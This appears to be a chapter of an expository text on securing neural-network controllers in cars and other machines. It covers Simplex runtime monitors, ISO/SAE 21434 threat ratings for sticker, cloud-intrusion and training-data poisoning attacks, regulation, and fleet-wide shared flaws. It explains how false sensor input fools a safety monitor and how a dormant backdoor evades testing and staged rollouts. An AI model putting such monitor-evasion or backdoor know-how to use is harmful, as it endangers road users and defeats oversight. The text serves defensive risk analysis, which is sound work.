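Engineers may not need to prove anything about the network if a simpler controller can overrule it. Lui Sha described this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a complex controller that nobody can verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch. The complex controller runs the machine while the simple one could still bring it to safety, and the switch hands control to the simple one just before that stops being true.

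For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller can be a rule that brakes hard. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed, b its braking power, A the strongest acceleration the network can command, and t the time until the next check. The network may keep control only if

d > v × t + ½ × A × t² + (v + A × t)² / (2 × b)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check if the network commands full acceleration, which is the worst case. The last term is the braking distance from the speed the car has reached by then. At 50 km/h, with A = 3 and b = 6 metres per second squared and a check every tenth of a second, the limit is about 18 metres.

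The guarantee holds whatever makes the network misbehave, whether a backdoor, flipped bits in its weights or stickers in its view, as long as the formula has the right numbers. Engineers only have to verify a few lines of arithmetic, the braking rule and the path to the brakes. They also have to stop an intruder on the computer running the network from changing the monitor, and a verified kernel like seL4 is well suited to isolating the monitor from the network.

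The limits in openpilot and the GPS rule that kept a simulated car in its lane are similar written checks on a network's output, though neither comes with a proof that the car can always reach safety. If a network does part of the checking, as it may at Waymo, that part has the same problems as the network it checks. For example, ACAS Xu is meant to step in when an aircraft is heading for a collision, and researchers gave that role to a network when they compressed its table.

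Sha's design also requires a safe fallback. A car can usually brake, but braking doesn't help if the car is about to be hit from behind, and a humanoid robot that stops moving may fall over. Hazards that are harder to describe, such as a child who might run into the road, are either left out of the formula or make the monitor brake so often that the car becomes useless.

The monitor's biggest security weakness is its reliance on d, the measured distance to the obstacle. If an attacker hides the obstacle or makes it appear 40 metres away when it is 15, the monitor calculates correctly from false input and leaves the network in control. If the monitor gets its distances from the same cameras and perception network as the controller, one altered object can cause errors in both. A separate radar makes this harder because the attacker has to produce consistent false readings in two different kinds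 of sensor. But a monitor that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle is also easier to trigger, because an attacker who only wants to stop the car needs to falsify the readings of just one.

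## How tampering and hijacking risks are assessed

Backup radars, verified monitors and audits of training data cost money, so carmakers have to decide which attacks justify them. They usually use a method from ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for car cybersecurity. The standard applies to all of a car's electronics and has no separate procedure for neural networks.

### The steps of a threat analysis

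Engineers call the method threat analysis and risk assessment, or TARA. They start by listing assets, the things an attacker could compromise, such as the commands sent from the driving computer to the motor and brakes. For each asset they write damage scenarios, which describe harm to road users but not the attack that causes it. In the running example, the damage scenario is that the car accelerates to 80 km/h past the 50 km/h sign and hits a pedestrian.

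A threat scenario then describes what an attacker does to the asset, such as forging commands to the motor. An attack path lists the steps the attacker would take to do this.

Analysts give each damage scenario an impact rating, from negligible to severe, for safety, money, operation and privacy. They give each attack path a feasibility rating, from very low to high, and if several paths lead to the same threat, they normally use the easiest. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix looks like this:

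| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last step, the carmaker decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it, share it with a supplier or insurer, or retain it. The carmaker must record its reasons if it shares a risk or retains one based on an assumption.

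### Three threats to the same car

Feasibility is the difficult rating. The standard doesn't prescribe a way to determine it but gives three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare. The most detailed one adds up points for five things the attacker needs:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
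| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several such items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose a carmaker considers three ways in which someone could make the car speed past the 50 sign. An intruder could break into the carmaker's cloud service, get from there into the car and send false commands to the motor. Someone could put stickers on the sign so that the network reads 80. Or someone could poison the training data so that the network accelerates whenever a sign has a yellow square on it. These ratings are illustrative, and another team could defend different ones:

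| | Cloud intrusion | Altered sign | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 34 |
| Feasibility | low | high | very low |
| Impact | severe | severe | severe |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The intruder may need months to find a chain of flaws but can practise on a car bought for the purpose. The stickers take a few weeks to design using a publicly available neural network and a few minutes to put up. The attacker poisoning the training data has to find out how the company selects its training clips, get enough altered ones accepted and wait for the next training run.

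The carmaker would reduce the risk from the cloud service by fixing known flaws and isolating the driving computer. To reduce the risk from the altered sign, it could compare the camera's reading with a map and retrain the network on altered signs, then accept the remaining risk. To protect the training data, it could restrict who may add clips and keep a signed record of every change.

Poisoning comes last in this table, but *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates its feasibility as high ("easy injection"). It rates hiding a vehicle from the network with a sticker as only medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The ratings differ mostly because they assume different attackers. The paper assumes someone who can upload images to the training set. An employee of a company that labels the clips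 might need a month (4), some skill (3), restricted knowledge (3) and an easy opportunity (1). This total of 11 would raise the risk value of poisoning from 2 to 5.

### The rating depends on the method

The simplest of the standard's three methods looks only at how the attacker connects to the car. A network connection gives high feasibility, a nearby connection such as Bluetooth gives medium, local access gives low and physical access gives very low. The remaining method uses part of a common severity score for software flaws:

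E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on the kind of access, C on the attack's complexity, P on the privileges the attacker needs and U on whether a user has to do something. For physical access, V is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91. The standard counts any E up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore rate every attack that requires physical access as very low, even if the manufacturer has left a debugging port open.

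A sticker on a sign doesn't fit any of the categories, since the attacker neither touches the car nor connects to it. If an analyst classifies it as physical, the threat gets a risk value of 2, although it scored 5 in the points table.

The points method can also give almost any rating to the same attack on the same computer with the same protection, depending on who the attacker is assumed to be. Breier and Hou rated an attack in which an electromagnetic pulse makes a car's computer skip the check on its own software. For the first person to develop the attack, the total is 27 points, which means very low feasibility. For someone who copies it using a spare unit in a laboratory, the total is 11, which means high feasibility. The rating is medium for a workshop employee and low for a stranger who has to remove and replace the unit unnoticed.

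### Ruling out the harder path

Breier and Hou define one attack path as dominating another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. The dominated path can be left for later.

This formalizes Schneier's argument that attackers take the easiest route, and it can be checked case by case. For an intruder who controls a computer that can send steering commands, sending false commands dominates altering the camera images. In the illustrative table, neither the cloud intrusion nor the altered sign dominates the other, because the intrusion takes longer but the sign requires the attacker to go to a particular place. A carmaker therefore can't use the cloud flaw to justify ignoring the sign.

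If engineers close the easy path, it no longer dominates, and the harder one may become the easiest that remains. Breier and Hou want analysts to repeat the comparison whenever this happens.

One review of ten published attacks on car components found that seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. The ten studies the reviewers chose are not a representative sample, and researchers may publish whatever is interesting, but the result agrees with the view that attackers seldom need sophisticated methods.

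### Attacks that work only sometimes

The points measure how much effort an attack takes, not how often it succeeds. This matters little for most software flaws, because an exploit that works once on a given version will usually work again. Stickers are less reliable. In the parking-roof test, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect on the cars.

Suppose a sticker makes 1 percent of passing cars misread a sign. Someone who wants to harm one particular driver will probably fail. Someone who doesn't care which car it is has a much better chance, because after 100 cars the probability of at least one misreading is

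1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

The stickers, the effort and the points are the same in both cases. The calculation also assumes that the outcome of each pass is independent of the others. On the parking roof, the two successful combinations worked in every run, so it may be more realistic to assume that a sticker almost always works on a few models and never works on the rest. Under that assumption, an attack on 100 cars of a resistant model would be no more likely to succeed than an attack on one.

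For unreliable hardware attacks, Breier and Hou count repeated attempts as extra time. This makes sense in a laboratory, where an attacker can try a thousand times on the same chip. But a driver passes an altered road sign only once, so an analyst would also need to record the attack's success rate and the number of chances the attacker gets, alongside the points.

### Flaws that stay open

After treatment, analysts rate the threat again, which works well for the cloud intrusion. If someone publishes the flaw, another attacker needs perhaps a week (1) and moderate skill (3) to use it, so the total drops from 23 to 4 and the risk value rises from 3 to 5. Once the carmaker sends out an update, the next attacker has to find a new flaw, and the total returns to about 23.

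Publishing a sticker attack on the sign has a lasting effect. Once a working design is public, anyone with a printer can use it, which brings the total down to 1. The carmaker can retrain the network on that design, but nobody knows how much harder this makes it to find another. Cars can stay in service for well over a decade, so attackers have plenty of time to look.

Breier and Hou propose a rule for hardware that would suit this case. They treat a low feasibility rating as a claim that the product resists the attack, which should not be accepted until a test or an evaluation supports it. A carmaker that applied this rule to its network would have to keep the sign at a risk value of 5 until it had tested the retrained network against new stickers designed by people who knew about the retraining. Even then, the test would cover only the attacks those people thought of.

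### Training outside the car

A TARA analyses an item, the standard's term for the parts of a vehicle that together perform a function. The item excludes the servers that train the network, the company that labels the clips and the customers' cars that record them. Pavlitska and colleagues list the training and update process as one of six assets in their analysis of a perception network, but set it aside because the known limitations of neural networks don't directly affect it. Their tables still include poisoned data as a threat to the network's behavior.

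Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the attacker's effort instead of estimating it. They used an ordinary desktop computer to train a network to read German road signs, and poisoned half of the training images, which cut the network's accuracy from 94 to 6 percent. The attack took 21 steps, 17 minutes, 9 percent of the processor's capacity and about 8 GB of graphics memory. They found no sound way to combine these figures into one number, so they reported them separately. No carmaker would release a network that was wrong 94 percent of the time, and the figures also leave out the step that is probably hardest for an outsider, getting the poisoned images into a carmaker's training data.

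The standard does extend beyond the car in its rules for working with suppliers, which call for a written agreement on who is responsible for what. A carmaker can use this agreement to demand records of where a supplier's training data came from. Those records are evidence about how the network was developed, and the research on backdoors showed that testing the finished network may add very little to them.

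### What the law requires of carmakers

UN Regulation 155 legally requires this kind of analysis. A manufacturer can't get a new type of car approved without a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the whole vehicle. An annex lists threats the assessment must consider, including stolen cryptographic keys and debugging ports left over from development. It also includes manipulated sensor data, though its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The manufacturer must watch for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the authority at least once a year. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024. The United States doesn't use the UN system, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

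UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates against tampering, record which software version each approved vehicle has, and check before every release whether the update affects anything that the authority approved. The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so it covers a file of neural network weights. The pre-release check is harder for weights than for conventional code. Engineers can compare two versions of a program and see, for example, that only the code for the windscreen wipers has changed. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and engineers can find out how that affected the driving only by testing all of it again.

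Two further documents deal with safety when there is no attack. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to recognize a muddy sign. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data.

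This division of work puts the same weakness under different rules. If mud makes the network read 50 as 80, the problem falls under ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats, but if stickers cause the same error, it falls under ISO/SAE 21434. Pavlitska and colleagues propose analysing the two together, and their example supports this well, since better training might fix both. But the safety half of their analysis rates how often a dangerous situation occurs. That is reasonable for mud, but a low rating would be misleading for an attack, because an attacker can create the situation at will.

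### Aviation

Aviation authorities have mostly approved software by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which developers derive by breaking the aircraft's requirements into smaller ones. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of regulators in September that a learned system's behavior may be difficult to describe fully through such requirements and can't be separated from the data that produced it.

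In November 2025, EASA published proposed rules that call for evidence of how developers chose, labelled and protected the data, and of how the trained model handles new inputs. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers of robots and driving networks use heavily. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

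The technical standard that would go with such rules was still a draft at the start of December 2026, so a company that wanted to certify a learned flight controller had no finished industry standard to follow. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, they were aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the draft as due on 31 December 2026, together with a report on information security for AI. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

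### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and to have measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and look for ways to bring the legal terms closer to those that machine-learning researchers use. No known measure prevents adversarial examples altogether, so what the Act requires in practice depends heavily on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

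Article 15 doesn't bind carmakers directly. Cars belong to a group of products that have their own approval laws, and the amended Act applies only a handful of its articles to high-risk AI in those products, according to *AI Act Documents* (2026). Article 15 is not among them. Instead, the Act changes the EU's vehicle safety regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in cars. The duty will apply to cars only through those rules, which the Commission has yet to write.

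An amendment to the Act in July 2026 extended the deadline for high-risk AI inside other regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

### Judging software by its supplier

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles. Starting with model year 2027, it bars the import and sale of passenger cars containing certain software from suppliers with a sufficient link to China or Russia. A ban on some hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software for automated driving at Level 3 and above, where the car does all of the driving at least some of the time. The automated-driving part does not cover Level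 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Applying this rule does not require finding a flaw, which is an advantage with neural networks because a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. It therefore makes some sense to ask whether the supplier can be trusted, or whether a government could force it to cooperate. The same questions apply to cloud services and updates, through which a supplier could reach every car at once.

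However, the test doesn't measure the quality of the software. The Jeep that Miller and Valasek took over would have passed, and so would an American company's network trained on data that someone else had poisoned. A supplier's nationality is evidence about only one kind of attacker. It also doesn't help with contributors who hide their identity. Engineers still don't know who was behind the name Jia Tan in the XZ attack.

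### Weapons and the time until someone intervenes

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) developed a framework for assessing the risk of weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He focuses more on how much damage a failure could do, whatever its cause, than on how an attacker gets in. He starts with the hazard of the task, which is much greater for an aircraft with 2,000-pound bombs than for a robot with a taser. Then he considers how long the machine could keep doing the wrong thing before a person corrects it. The hazard and this delay, together with the machine's speed, range and ammunition, determine how much damage it could do. Finally, he considers the total damage if all identical machines fail at once, since a flaw in one is likely to exist in all of them.

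A hypothetical drone carries six missiles and attacks two targets a minute. If an operator must approve each target and notices the first mistake, the drone hits at most one wrong target. If the operator only supervises and needs a minute to react, it may hit two. If the radio link is jammed, it may fire all six. Fifty drones with the same flaw could fire 300 missiles at the wrong targets before anybody could stop them.

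Scharre's example of a shared failure comes from conventional software. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, and the pilots nearly lost the aircraft. If one of them had crossed a day earlier, its failure would have warned the other pilots.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but sets no minimum time for a human decision. It also calls for realistic testing, protection against tampering, and senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

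The department has since put more weight on speed, and its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adoption at "wartime speed". In response ARI, a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for defences that have to react faster. ARI argues that without those seconds a supervisor approves whatever the machine proposes. Five seconds would shorten Scharre's time until correction, because the correction could come before the first shot. But it is doubtful that a person could recognise an altered image or a poisoned target list in that time, especially if the display shows the network's own interpretation of the scene.

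### A million copies of one flaw

Scharre's last question matters for cars too. Imagine a fleet of a million vehicles, and two ways in which it could suffer losses over a year. In one, each vehicle has its own independent chance of one in a million of failing. In the other, all the vehicles share a flaw, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody exploits it in all of them. The expected loss is the same:

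1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 vehicle.

Everything else about the two cases is different:

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 vehicle | 1 vehicle |
| Chance of no loss at all | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of losing all of them | 1 in 10^6,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A fleet with independent failures will have at least one crash in about 63 percent of years, and its owner can learn from each one. The fleet with the shared flaw will almost certainly have no crashes until all its vehicles crash on the same day. The two fleets are not equally safe, even though they average the same number of crashes, because hospitals can treat the victims of one crash but not of a million at once.

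Assuming equal probabilities also understates the risk from the shared flaw. Accidents are not deliberate, but attackers choose their targets, and a flaw that disables a million cars is worth far more effort to a hostile state than one that disables a single car.

The safety rating in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) does not reflect how many cars an attack could affect. All three threats to the example car were rated severe because each could kill someone. But the sign endangers the cars that drive past it, while the cloud service and the poisoned weights could affect every car of that model. EVITA, an earlier European method, had an extra severity class for fatal injuries in several vehicles. Breier and Hou similarly ask whether a successful attack on hardware stays with one unit or extends to others. One of their remedies is to give every car its own cryptographic key, so that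 a stolen key opens only one car.

Both networks and conventional software can fail across a whole fleet, because manufacturers install copies of the same system in many vehicles. The flaw in the Jeep led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles, and every F-22 in the group had the same date-line bug. If anything, flaws in conventional software spread further, because different carmakers' networks may run on the same operating system and runtime. Separately trained networks share some weaknesses, but stickers designed to fool other networks have worked poorly on commercial cars, which suggests that the overlap between brands is limited.

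The network also has one advantage in how many cars an attack can reach, because a sticker works only where someone puts it up. A backdoor could affect many cars at once, but only if most cars encounter its trigger at about the same time or an intruder can send the trigger to them.

A compromised network is harder to correct than conventional software. A carmaker can limit a bad update by sending it to 1 percent of the fleet first, which exposes 10,000 cars out of a million. This catches mistakes that show up in ordinary driving, but a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered would go unnoticed in the trial and reach the other 990,000 cars. If someone then used it, engineers could return every car to the previous network within days, but that network may have been trained on the same poisoned clips. The engineers who fixed the Jeep knew which defence had failed, whereas those working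 on the network might have to take the cars off the road, or let them drive, while they looked for the cause.
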